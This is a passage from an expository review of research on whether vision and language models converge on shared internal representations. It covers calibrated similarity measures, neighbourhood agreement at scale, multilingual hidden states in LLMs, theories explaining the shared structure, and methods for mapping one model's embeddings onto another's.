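Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects without relying on formulas. They keep the images in order and shuffle the captions, so that images no longer go with their own captions. Each model's internal geometry stays exactly as it was, and only the correspondence between the two models disappears. They then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, and note the highest score. After several hundred shuffles, they set a threshold τ that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time. If s is the score with the correct captions, the calibrated score is

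(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if s is below the threshold. For example, a CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25, while an mKNN of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kinds of models and the same number of Wikipedia images as Huh and colleagues. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's ability:

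| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a formula that corrects for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Procrustes distance, which measures how closely the best rotation aligns one space with the other, also lost most of its trend. The researchers conclude that global convergence largely disappears, while convergence in local neighbourhoods remains.

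The finding is about growth in similarity, not whether similarity exists. All 204 pairs scored above chance on both the global and the neighbourhood measures. A correlation of 0.45 isn't negligible, though the small-sample version of CKA shows no trend.

The models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on the exact distances between them. Gröger and colleagues compared the distances using a version of CKA in which only very short distances count. Its raw scores were close to 1 but fell to about zero after calibration.

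Based on this evidence, Gröger and colleagues proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. The same pattern appeared in video models. Larger ones shared more neighbours with language models, but the calibrated CKA scores showed no trend.

### From a thousand images to fifteen million

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) questioned the neighbourhood evidence. With only 1,024 images, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, because the dataset contains nothing closer. Two models can then share nearest neighbours simply because there are few alternatives. For example, a photograph of a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models if the dataset contains only one other car. In a larger dataset, its nearest neighbour in the vision model may be a car in the same pose,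 while the nearest neighbour in the language model is a caption about the same make of car.

The researchers compared the nearest neighbours of items in a DINOv2 model and a 3-billion-parameter version of OpenLLaMA as they added more images and captions. They removed duplicates, which would have inflated the agreement. As the set grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that the two models had in common fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. The share of items with the same single nearest neighbour fell from 5.8% to 0.1%.

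These scores are still far above chance, because the overlap expected by chance shrinks as the dataset grows. With 15 million items and k = 10, it is less than one in a million. But Koepke and colleagues argue that above-chance scores do not show that models have converged on the same representation. Identical representations would give every item the same neighbours in a dataset of any size, so an overlap of about 1% is evidence only of a partial resemblance.

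They checked several other explanations for the fall. The pattern stayed the same when they chose the best layers again at each dataset size and when they used other models. New captions of about 500 words, written by a Gemini model for a million of the images, raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the dataset grew. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, lost at most half of their agreement over a range in which agreement between text and images fell about fiftyfold. A large dataset therefore doesn't sharply lower the measure for every pair of models.

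Agreement between text and images survived at a coarser level. When the researchers kept the number of neighbours, k, at 1% of the dataset, the score stayed stable as the dataset grew. In a dataset of a million items, that means comparing each item's 10,000 nearest neighbours. Similarly, the trend with language ability vanished among a million items with k = 10 but returned when k was 1% of the dataset.

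Koepke and colleagues then tested where agreement breaks down, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. RSA between a vision model and a language model was 0.75 when they kept only the three directions in which each model's embeddings varied most, and fell to 0.55 when they included all the directions. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed with all the directions included, so the extra directions weren't just noise. Vision models seem to share one way of arranging fine details, and language models another.

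More detailed captions increased the similarity between text and images only until the captions reached 100 to 250 words. The similarity was then still well below the level for two models of the same kind. Huh and colleagues had anticipated a limit because images and texts differ in what they contain, and this may account for part of the gap. But if missing detail in the captions were the whole problem, scores should have kept rising as the captions got longer.

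The trend with language ability also weakened for newer models. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line to the results for 19 models that Huh and colleagues had used, and tested whether it predicted the scores of 36 others. It partly did on two benchmarks of basic language skill, but on four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge it did worse than guessing the newer models' average score. The newest models in the test date from 2025, so the result doesn't cover the much stronger ones released since. The experiment also used a fixed set of vision models, and convergence might continue if language and vision models improved together.

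Most images have many possible captions, and most captions fit many images. When Koepke and colleagues added more images for each caption, mKNN fell from 0.119 to 0.012, but CKA and RSA hardly changed. mKNN fell because an image's neighbours were now mostly other images with the same caption, while the neighbours of its caption were captions of different images. This result counts against mKNN more than against the hypothesis, and Koepke and colleagues treat it as a limitation of the measure.

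### Is the agreement local, coarse or global?

Gröger and colleagues say that their result refines the platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it. If two models matched in every distance, they would also match in every neighbourhood, so the platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but not the reverse. Earlier reports of convergence can therefore still count as evidence for the weaker, Aristotelian claim. The logic is sound, but the weaker claim allows models to differ considerably. In the example with six words, models C and D share every nearest neighbour and still disagree about whether taxes are closer to dogs or to violins.

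Koepke and colleagues object to the word "local" because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the dataset, the level at which agreement survives in larger datasets. They argue that the local agreement Gröger and colleagues found and the global agreement that faded both reflect the same coarse overlap. They seem right about the scale of the neighbourhoods, but their argument doesn't explain why the local measure kept its trend after calibration while the global one lost most of it.

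CKA covers the whole dataset and depends on the sizes of similarities, while mKNN covers small neighbourhoods and depends only on which items are in them. Either difference could explain their contrasting results, as *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out. To separate the two explanations, the study compared minimum spanning trees, each the shortest network of links that connects all the items. This comparison covers the whole dataset but depends only on which items are linked. The study found convergence in these trees and took it as a sign of shared global structure.

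Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) re-examined that result in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. Comparing trees therefore mostly repeats what mKNN with k = 1 already measures. The trees shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but the researchers could not establish that the number of these shared links grows with model size.

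Shi and colleagues also found a problem with calibration that helps the case for the platonic hypothesis. Suppose one pair of layers scores 0.60 on CKA with a chance level of 0.20, and another scores 0.72 with a chance level of 0.70. The search for the highest score picks the second pair, and calibration reduces its score to 0.07. The first pair, which has the real similarity, would have kept a calibrated score of 0.50. If larger models have more layers with high chance levels, calibrating the maximum can therefore hide a real increase in similarity. For the LLaMA family, calibration turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85, and they could predict the drop from the features of each model on its own. When they compared fixed layers, either middle or final, the trend with size kept its direction after calibration. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

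Koepke and colleagues found that among the 19 older language models, RSA with vision models rose with language ability, even after calibration. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, accounted for 60% of the variation in RSA. RSA uses all the distances in the dataset, so some global agreement did grow for these models. The newer models did not continue that trend.

The papers' accounts of the falling scores in large datasets differ less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues prove that, with k fixed, each item's nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger dataset, so mKNN compares the models over shorter distances. They call the fall in scores at least partly an effect of scale. Koepke and colleagues describe the same mechanism, but their main point is that text and image models arrange items differently over those short distances. Both sets of findings fit the modest conclusion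 that vision and language models group broadly similar things in much the same way, but are much less alike in the details.

### Two language models reading the same text

The evidence from text alone is much stronger. Koepke and colleagues used pairs of language models as a control for their comparisons of text and images:

| Measure | Two language models | A language model and a vision model |
|---|---|---|
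| mKNN, k = 1 | 0.59–0.62, for datasets of 1,024 to a million | 0.058 for 1,024 items, 0.001 for 15 million |
| RSA on 1,024 images with captions by Gemini | 0.92–0.99 | 0.48–0.64, rising with caption length |

The mKNN scores for language models come from two sizes of OpenLLaMA, with 3 billion and 13 billion parameters, which are likely to be more alike than most models because they belong to the same family. The RSA scores come from four pairs of language models. With the original Wikipedia captions, which are often very short, a pair from different families scored only 0.75. In a separate ImageNet test, six language models from several families produced nearly the same similarity rankings for captions within a single category, with RSA between 0.94 and 0.98. The similarity between language models therefore extends to fine distinctions as well as broad ones, at least for descriptions of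 photographs.

The researchers used these results as a reference level and not to look for a trend, so they don't show that language models become more alike as they grow. The texts were also all of one kind, and scores for legal arguments, jokes or computer code could be lower. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* makes the general point that similarity depends on the input data as well as the models.

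Calibration doesn't rule out simple explanations either. Shuffling the items shows that two models agree more than they would by chance, but part of that agreement could come from captions that share words, which almost any text embedding would place close together. Embeddings based only on word counts would be a useful comparison, as sentence length and word position were in the studies of brain activity.

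Two models with a high RSA score can also differ in many details. The two OpenLLaMA models come from the same family and were given identical captions, yet the nearest neighbour differed between them for about four captions in ten.

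## Why separate models and different languages come to share structure

When two models embed the same caption, their embeddings may agree partly because the words are the same. Translations mostly avoid this problem. An English sentence and its Polish translation share few words, so if a model gives them similar hidden states, the similarity must come from something other than shared words. In multilingual LLMs, the hidden states of translated sentences are most alike in the middle layers and more specific to each language near the input and output.

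### One model, several languages

An early explanation was that models translate everything into English internally. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was 89.7% English. It used the logit lens, which computes next-token probabilities from a middle layer's hidden state as if it were the final layer's. When the largest model translated words into Chinese, the first 40 of its 80 layers gave no sensible word. From layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more probable than the Chinese one, even when the source word was French or German. The Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers.

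But the logit lens can detect only the part of a hidden state that bears directly on the next token, and most of each hidden state pointed in other directions. Wendler and colleagues concluded that the middle layers represent concepts in a space closer to English than to other languages, which is different from translating the input into English first.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, went further and changed the hidden states. They gave a 32-layer Llama-2 model two prompts, such as one for translating "book" from German into Italian and one for translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the hidden state of the last token in the first prompt into the same layer of the second, and let the model finish. The output depended on the layer:

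| Layer of the copied hidden state | Most probable output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as without the copy |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | "Book" in Italian |

On average across 200 pairs of prompts, copying the hidden state in layers 12 to 16 changed the output language but not the concept, so the model can represent language and concept separately.

The model might still represent the German "book" and the French "book" separately, with a converter for each pair of languages. To test this, the researchers took hidden states for one concept from prompts in five different language pairs, averaged them, and inserted the average into a second prompt at the position of the word to translate. If each language represented the concept separately, averaging should make it harder to translate. Instead, the model translated the average into Chinese better than it translated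 a hidden state from a single prompt. Averaging over prompts in the same language pair did not improve translation in this way.

One weakness is that Chinese was among the five input languages, so the average included a hidden state for the correct answer. A further experiment avoids this by having the model write English definitions from averages that included no English words. These definitions were as good as or better than those it wrote when given the English word. However, Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts, not words that belong to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

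Anthropic researchers reported similar swaps with individual features in the Transformer Circuits Thread (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they identified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were among the influential features for all three. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each question. They could also replace "small" with "hot", or change the output language. But they had to make the replacement features about four times as strong as usual before the answer changed, which suggests these features are only part of the mechanism.

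The researchers also compared paragraphs with their translations and found that the active features overlapped most in the middle layers. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. English was still the default output language.

These swaps are evidence of shared coordinates, because a hidden state or feature from one language works unchanged in another.

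Languages can come to share structure in a model even when none of them dominates the training data. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and another on only French, German, Arabic and Chinese. In all of these models, the features in the middle layers were the most evenly active across languages. Harrasse and colleagues call this an architectural property, meaning it comes from the network's design. But all their models were transformers, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the design from the effect of language itself. Their four-layer models had no such peak, which may mean that depth matters, but they also trained those models on different text, a set of simple stories.

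### Languages with the same upper grammar

Doshi and colleagues attribute the pattern to the data. They assume that sentences have several levels, from abstract content at the top to words at the bottom, and that languages share the upper levels and differ in the lower ones. They designed their artificial languages to have this structure.

A much smaller example shows how it works. Suppose that in both languages a sentence consists of either P followed by Q, or R followed by T. These symbols never appear in the text. Each language has its own way of turning them into words:

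| Hidden symbol | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| P | ka mo | zu bi |
| Q | re li | ne do |
| R | ka li | zu do |
| T | mo re | bi ne |

In language A, the word after "ka mo" must be "re", because the rules lead from "ka mo" up to P, across to Q, and down to "re". In language B, the rules lead from "zu bi" up to P, across to Q, and down to "ne". The first and last steps depend on the language, but the middle step is the same in both.

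In such a small language, a model could memorise that "re" follows "ka mo". The languages in the experiments had four levels, 16 symbols and four ways of expanding each symbol, which allows about 17 billion sentences per language. A model can't memorise all of those from a training set of, for example, a million sentences. But the earlier words affect what comes next only through the hidden symbols they belong to, so a model that recovers those symbols has the information it needs to predict the next word.

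The best possible predictor for such a language uses an algorithm called belief propagation. A belief here is a list of probabilities, one for each symbol that could be at a given place in the sentence's structure. For a symbol b that expands into two parts, the algorithm calculates

u(b) = Σ u₁(a₁) u₂(a₂)

where the sum runs over every pair a₁a₂ that b can expand into, and u₁ and u₂ are the beliefs about the first and second part. After "ka" alone, the first word is certain and the second could be any of the four words in language A, so P and R each get 1 × ¼ and are equally likely. After "ka mo", P gets 1 and R gets 0. The algorithm repeats this up to the highest level and then works downwards to the next word, which takes seven steps in a language with four levels.

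Doshi and colleagues then suppose that each layer of a network carries out one step. Early layers hold information about the words and low-level symbols of one language. Middle layers hold estimates of the upper symbols, which are the same for a sentence and its translation. Late layers return to the words of one language. Similarity between translations should therefore peak in the middle layers, but it shouldn't be perfect even there, because the network still needs the low-level information to choose the next word.

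When the researchers trained eight-layer transformers on these languages, similarity followed this pattern and was higher for languages that shared more levels. A linear map could also predict the algorithm's beliefs from the transformers' hidden states, at roughly the layers where the theory places them. As the training set grew, the transformers' prediction error fell in steps. Each step matched the theoretical error of a predictor that had learned one more level of the grammar.

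The same reasoning applies to two models that are each trained on only one of the languages, because both have to recover the upper symbols to predict well. If two sentences in language A have similar upper structure, so do their translations in language B, and each model will tend to place its own pair close together. Doshi and colleagues trained such pairs of models and found much the same rise and fall across the layers as in a single bilingual model. The two models need not use the same directions for P or Q, but this doesn't affect neighbour-based measures.

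Similarity does not always peak in the middle layers. If every sentence has a structure of the same shape, a network can combine all the downward steps into its last layer, so that similarity peaks just before the output. The transformers learned this shortcut when the training text contained no mixed-language sentences. The main experiments used a mixing rate of 10%, which consistently produced a peak in the middle. Doshi and colleagues argue that the shortcut won't work for natural languages, because the shape of a sentence varies and a model has to infer it. In a version of the artificial languages where symbols could expand into two or three parts, the peak was again at intermediate layers.

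### Tests on English and Polish

Doshi and colleagues also tested OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter LLM, on English and Polish sentence pairs from European Parliament proceedings. They found each sentence's nearest neighbour in one language, then checked how highly that neighbour's translation ranked among the neighbours of the original sentence's translation. They scaled the average rank so that 0 means identical neighbourhoods and 1 means unrelated ones. The neighbourhoods were most similar in the middle layers, as they were for the artificial languages.

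This match is only moderate support, because researchers designed the theory to explain a pattern they already knew about. A new prediction is a better test. According to the theory, each layer on the way up adds more abstract information but also carries along information about the words. Removing whatever can be predicted from the previous layer should therefore make the hidden states of translations more alike. Doshi and colleagues did this with a linear prediction, and in most layers of both OLMo-3-7B and Mistral-7B, the remainder was more similar across languages than the full hidden states. The result supports the idea that abstract information builds up layer by layer, but it doesn't show that the information takes the form of a grammar, since any process that moves from words to concepts could have the same effect.

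The theory is also only roughly right about languages with little training text. It correctly predicts that they will be less similar to the dominant language. In the artificial languages, a tenfold increase in a language's share of the data reduced the score by a factor of about 3. In a real LLM, a tenfold increase in a language's presence online, a rough stand-in for its share of the training data, was associated with a reduction by a factor of only about 1.6.

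### Mixed-language text and shared coordinates

The swaps in Llama-2 and Claude require shared coordinates, which the common grammar alone does not produce. In the small example, a model could represent P in one direction for language A and another for language B and still predict both languages perfectly. But to predict a mixed sentence such as "zu bi re li", the model has to learn that Q in language A can follow P in language B, which is easier if P has the same representation in both languages.

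Doshi and colleagues varied the probability ε that a part of a sentence appears in the other language. The number of training sentences needed before a readout transferred between the languages was roughly proportional to 1/ε, so a tenth of the mixing required about ten times as many sentences. This is because the model learns the connection only from mixed passages, and their number is proportional to ε times the size of the training set.

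Experiments with natural text disagree about how much mixing matters. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) compares 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with and without documents that switch between languages. Without those documents, a score for the similarity of hidden states across languages fell from 0.66 to 0.43, and benchmark results dropped by about five points. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 40.5 to 66.0. The comparison model also had some of its documents replaced, so the new documents are unlikely to have caused these changes.

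*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that removing bilingual text, which made up only about 2% of the pretraining data, badly damaged translation but left other cross-language tasks largely unaffected. Translation depended on parallel text, in which the same content appears in both languages, rather than on text that switches between them.

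The second result is hard to reconcile with Doshi and colleagues' view that transfer between languages depends on shared coordinates. One possible explanation is that real languages are less separate than the artificial ones, which had no words in common. French and English documents share many names, numbers and borrowed words even when nobody deliberately mixes the languages, and these could connect the two languages as mixed sentences do in the artificial data. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

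### Signal, bias and noise

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, by researchers at MIT, starts from objects and their attributes instead of grammar. The Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is a tourist attraction and a piece of transport infrastructure, while an ordinary tunnel is only the latter. The researchers propose that a model's vector for an object X is approximately a sum of directions, one for each of its attributes:

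f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η

Z is a long list with a 1 for each attribute that X has and a 0 for each that it lacks. M gives the strength of each attribute in the model, and ⊙ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry. A contains the direction that the model uses for each attribute. Only Z is the same for every model, so the researchers call it the signal. Differences in A and M are bias, which comes from a model's design and training, and η is noise, the random error that comes from limited data.

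Suppose every object has four attributes of equal strength, the attributes' directions are at right angles to each other, and there is no noise. The cosine between two objects' vectors is then the number of attributes they share divided by four. Two objects that share three attributes have a cosine of 0.75 in every model, even if the models use different directions for those attributes. The account therefore explains how models can have similar geometry without shared coordinates.

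It also suggests why models agree more about neighbours than about the whole arrangement. The researchers prove that, if bias and noise are small enough, objects that share many attributes will be close together in every model. For objects with little in common, the signal is weak and bias or noise can outweigh it. The proof doesn't determine which of many very similar objects is closest. That would fit the low agreement between text and image models in datasets of millions, where small differences in M or η could decide the order.

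The researchers tested each part of the account on 30 sets of embeddings from language, image and combined models with up to 4 billion parameters. To test the signal, they used sparse autoencoders to extract features from captioned photographs, then compared the nearest neighbours based on these features with those based on the original vectors. The feature-based neighbours usually agreed better across models, especially between text and images. However, sparse autoencoders don't find a unique set of features, and the researchers discarded very common and very rare ones. Some of the improvement may come from this filtering rather than from recovering real attributes.

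To reduce bias, they subtracted each model's average vector from all its vectors, which raised the agreement for every pair of models. To study noise, they compared how LLMs and text-embedding models arrange common and rare English words. Agreement was higher for common words and fell for rarer ones, roughly in line with 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency. Statistical errors normally shrink at this rate as data increases, so a word a hundred times rarer should have about ten times the noise. The trend remained when they used only words that are a single token in every model, or only words from one part of speech.

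### What the theories predict and what they assume

The two theories are compatible, since the upper symbols of a grammar could themselves be attributes in the MIT researchers' sense. Both also predict that more training data makes models more alike. Otherwise they mostly address different questions:

| Question | Shared grammar | Signal, bias and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Where in a network is similarity highest? | In the middle layers | No prediction |
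| Which inputs do models represent most alike? | Translations between closely related, well-represented languages | Frequent items, whose vectors contain less noise |
| How can researchers make the similarity clearer? | Remove what the previous layer predicts | Subtract the average vector, or extract sparse features |
| When do two languages share coordinates? | When the training text mixes them enough | No prediction |

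Both theories assume a common source behind the data. In the artificial languages, every sentence has an exact translation because the researchers generate both versions from the same upper structure. In the MIT formula, Z depends only on the object, not on the language or the model. Real languages don't always divide up meanings the same way. French uses "savoir" for knowing a fact and "connaître" for knowing a person, while English uses "know" for both. A language may also have a word, like "Waldeinsamkeit", that speakers of other languages can only paraphrase. Neither theory predicts how much structure two real languages, or text and images, share, so researchers have to measure that separately.

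The theories also don't identify the common source, which could be the world that all the texts describe or could be other texts. Developers train many LLMs on overlapping collections of web pages, and much online text is translated from another language. Two models could recover the same Z because both learned from accurate descriptions of bridges, or because both learned from copies of the same encyclopedia article, including its mistakes.

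## Fitting a map between two models from matched examples

Similarity scores such as CKA and mKNN measure how alike two spaces are, but converting a vector from one model into a vector from another requires a map. The most direct way to get one is to embed the same texts with both models and fit a function that takes each of the first model's vectors close to the second model's vector for the same text.

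The idea is older than LLMs. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, used it to translate single words. They trained separate word vectors on English and Spanish text and took the 5,000 most frequent English words with their Spanish translations. They then looked for the matrix W that minimised

Σ ‖Wx − z‖²

where x is the vector of an English word and z the vector of its translation. Each number in Wx is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, so W is a linear map. When they applied W to the next 1,000 words, the nearest of about 107,000 Spanish vectors was the listed translation 33% of the time. With several billion words of training text, this rose to 53%, even though synonyms counted as errors. Similar spelling can't explain the result. Matching words by spelling alone gave 13% for Spanish and only 5% for Czech, where the linear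 map still reached 27%.

### Allowing only rotations

Mikolov and colleagues allowed any matrix, so W could stretch the space in some directions and squash it in others. If two models have similar geometry, that shouldn't be necessary. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation or reflection Q that brings one set of vectors as close as possible to another:

minimise Σ ‖Qxᵢ − yᵢ‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

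Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the two models' vectors for the same text. The condition on the right means that Q leaves all lengths and angles unchanged. Because the lengths are fixed, making the distances small is the same as making the dot products between Qxᵢ and yᵢ large, and this has an exact solution in three steps:

1. Put the first model's vectors in the columns of a matrix X and the second model's in the same order in Y, and calculate M = YXᵀ.
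2. Split M by singular value decomposition into M = UΣVᵀ. This writes any matrix as a rotation or reflection (Vᵀ), then a stretch along the axes (Σ), then another rotation or reflection (U).
3. Drop the stretch. The answer is Q = UVᵀ.

In the three-word example, suppose a researcher knows the positions of dog and tax in both models and wants to predict puppy's position in model B. Model A has dog at (1, 0) and tax at (0, 1), so X is the identity matrix and M equals Y, whose columns are B's vectors for dog and tax, (0, 1) and (−1, 0). M is a quarter turn with no stretch, so Q = M, which turns any point (a, b) into (−b, a). Q moves puppy from (0.8, 0.6) to (−0.6, 0.8), which is its position in model B. If B's vector for tax were twice as long, M would contain a stretch, but step 3 would remove it, leaving Q unchanged.

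One pair would not have been enough to determine the map. Swapping the two coordinates also takes dog to (0, 1), and the method allows this because it is a reflection. But the swap would put puppy at (0.6, 0.8), where the nearest word in model B is dog.

Real models match only approximately, so it matters how quickly the fit gets worse as their geometries diverge. Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, proved a limit. If the dot products in two D-dimensional spaces differ by δ on average (more precisely, if the mean squared difference is at most δ²), the best rotation leaves a mean squared distance between matching vectors of at most

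√(2D) δ

For vectors of length 1 with 768 dimensions and a δ of 0.01, the limit is 0.39, which corresponds to an average cosine of at least 0.80 between matching vectors. When δ is above about 0.05, the limit exceeds 2, the value for unrelated vectors, so it gives no useful guarantee. The limit describes the worst case, and Maystre and colleagues found distances well below it for every pair among seven text-embedding models.

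They also tested the rotations in a search task, with one model embedding the documents and another the queries. Search across models failed almost completely without a map but worked with a rotation. In two of three document collections, replacing a weak query model with a stronger one could greatly improve the results without changing the document vectors. Rotations consistently beat unrestricted linear maps in these upgrades, probably because they preserve the stronger model's geometry. Performance levelled off at about 10,000 matched texts. In *mini-vec2vec*, Dar (2025) learned a linear map without any matched texts.

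### Describing each text by its similarity to anchors

Researchers can avoid fitting a map by describing each item by its cosines to a few reference items, as in Maiorca's method. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, introduced this approach and called the reference items anchors:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₘ))

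Two models that differ only by a rotation, such as A and B, give identical lists. The length of the list depends only on the number of anchors, so the models can have different numbers of dimensions.

Moschella and colleagues tried this on about 20,000 English words with vectors from word2vec and FastText, a similar method trained on different text. A word's two vectors had an average cosine of 0.01. With each word represented instead by its similarities to 300 randomly chosen anchor words, the average cosine was 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other space was usually the word itself.

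They then trained a classifier to tell good product reviews from bad ones using the vectors of an English language model, and gave it vectors from models for other languages. The anchors were English reviews and their machine translations. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number out of 100:

| Language of the reviews | Original vectors | Cosines to anchors |
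|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 |

The classifier had never received a vector from the Spanish, French or Japanese model. Anchors from Wikipedia, which has little in common with product reviews, worked nearly as well for Spanish and slightly better for Japanese.

Cosines discard the length of a vector, which can contain useful information, and they change if one model's whole space is shifted away from the origin. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* that random anchors and cosines gave unstable results between small language models such as GPT-2 and TinyLlama. They replaced single anchors with learned averages of many texts, and the cosine with a measure that first centres each space and evens out its spread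 in all directions. With these changes, a classifier trained on an English model's lists scored 92.0 on a French model's lists in a similar review task, up from 68.6. A classifier trained on the French model's own vectors scored 93.8.

### What a flexible map can hide

A successful map doesn't prove that two models have much in common. Suppose that model B had tax at (0.6, 0.8), close to dog, although the two words are unrelated in model A. An unrestricted linear map could still take A's dog and tax exactly to B's, but a rotation couldn't, because it preserves angles. In general, an unrestricted linear map between spaces with d dimensions can fit any d independent pairs perfectly, even wrong pairs made by shuffling the texts. A perfect fit on those pairs is therefore no evidence that the models are similar, and only new texts can show whether the map captures a real similarity.

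Even new examples may not be enough. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, studied model stitching, which feeds the output of one network's early layers into another network's later layers through a small trained layer, essentially a linear map. In one test, they connected a network trained on patches of plain colour to one trained on greyscale images of handwritten digits. The combined network classified new colour patches with 100% accuracy, although the patches contained no digits. In another test, they connected a network for photographs to one that recognises birdsong. At the last layer, the combination classified photographs from ten categories with 88.4% accuracy, compared with the birdsong network's 78.0% on its own task.

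When they replaced the first network with random vectors scattered around one centre per class, the last layers of a photograph classifier still sorted the vectors with 100% accuracy.

Smith and colleagues explain the results by clustering. If the first network's vectors form a tight cluster for each class, the map only has to send each cluster to one of the second network's classes, and any pairing of clusters with classes works. New examples fall in the same clusters as the old ones, so the map also passes the held-out test. They could also train a map that made a digit classifier label every digit as the next one up. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2026) accepts the criticism and attributes the problem to the fact that stitching does not account for which input changes each model ignores.

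A test that requires finding the individual text is harder to pass by matching clusters alone. If the vectors within each cluster are random noise, nothing connects one vector to a particular vector in the other space, so a map could find the right cluster but not the right item. A high score therefore means little unless we know what kind of map the researchers allowed, how many pairs they used to fit it, and what the held-out test required.

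### Five models in one space

In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) used a restricted map and this harder kind of test. They took five small models from different developers, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and left them unchanged. Four were transformers, and the fifth, Mamba, is a state-space model, which compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size summary instead of looking back at individual tokens.

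The researchers wrote 160 short texts in eight categories, including facts, questions and grammatical nonsense, and later a second set of 160 to check the results. For each text, they averaged a model's final-layer hidden states over the tokens and kept the 100 directions in which the texts varied most. They then used generalised Procrustes analysis, which extends the two-model method to several models. It rotates every model's vectors towards the average of all five rather than towards a single reference model, recalculates the average, and repeats until the result stops changing.

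They fitted the rotations on 128 texts and tested them on the other 32, repeating this so that every text was tested once. Top-1 retrieval averaged 0.91 on the first set and 0.93 on the second, where chance is 0.03. Clusters alone can't explain this, because a method that could identify only a text's category would find the right text among the 32 at most a quarter of the time.

Separate unrestricted linear maps for each pair of models scored lower than the rotation, at 0.82 and 0.85. Such a map can have about 4.2 million weights to estimate from 128 texts, while a rotation in 100 dimensions has only 4,950 free parameters. The rotation did better partly because it is less able to fit noise, but it would still have done badly if the final layers had very different geometry.

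Different measures can rank the same pairs of models differently. Pairs that included Mamba had the lowest agreement on nearest neighbours, but the best linear map, with a score of 0.97, was between Mamba and one of the transformers.

The researchers next tried kinds of text that they had not used to fit the rotations, with ten texts of each kind and a chance baseline of 0.10:

| New texts | Top-1 retrieval |
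|---|---|
| Commands and plain lists | 0.90 |
| Ordinary prose with many numbers | 0.81 |
| Mathematical expressions | 0.30 |
| Notation with many symbols and fewer numerals | 0.24 |

The rotations therefore transferred to English sentences of an unfamiliar form but not to mathematical and logical notation. The models may still represent notation in similar ways. Computer code and foreign-language text also did badly at first, but when the researchers included some of each in the fitting set, retrieval for new examples rose from 0.45 to 0.84, and the score for the original categories fell by only 0.02. The 100 directions that matter most for English prose may miss much of what distinguishes one piece of code from another. Adding notation to the fitting set might help too, but the study doesn't report trying it.

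The evidence is also limited because the researchers wrote all the texts themselves, and the test was to find one text among 32, which is much easier than finding one among millions. As a practical use, they tried to predict from a question's position in the shared space whether a given model would answer it correctly. One model, Pythia, failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of 24 factual ones correctly, so the predictions seemed to work for it because the space separated arithmetic from facts. Among the factual questions alone, they found no reliable signal.

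### Why the middle layers did badly

In the middle layers, the rotations retrieved the right text only 26 to 40% of the time, compared with 56 to 67% for the separate linear maps. This seems to conflict with the finding that translated sentences are most alike in the middle layers of a multilingual model.

The results differ partly because the two comparisons use different texts. The layers near the input and output depend most on the exact words. Gabriel and colleagues gave every model the same words, which should make the models look more alike in those layers, and retrieval at the first layer was indeed 0.99. When the texts are translations, the words differ, so the peak stays in the middle layers.

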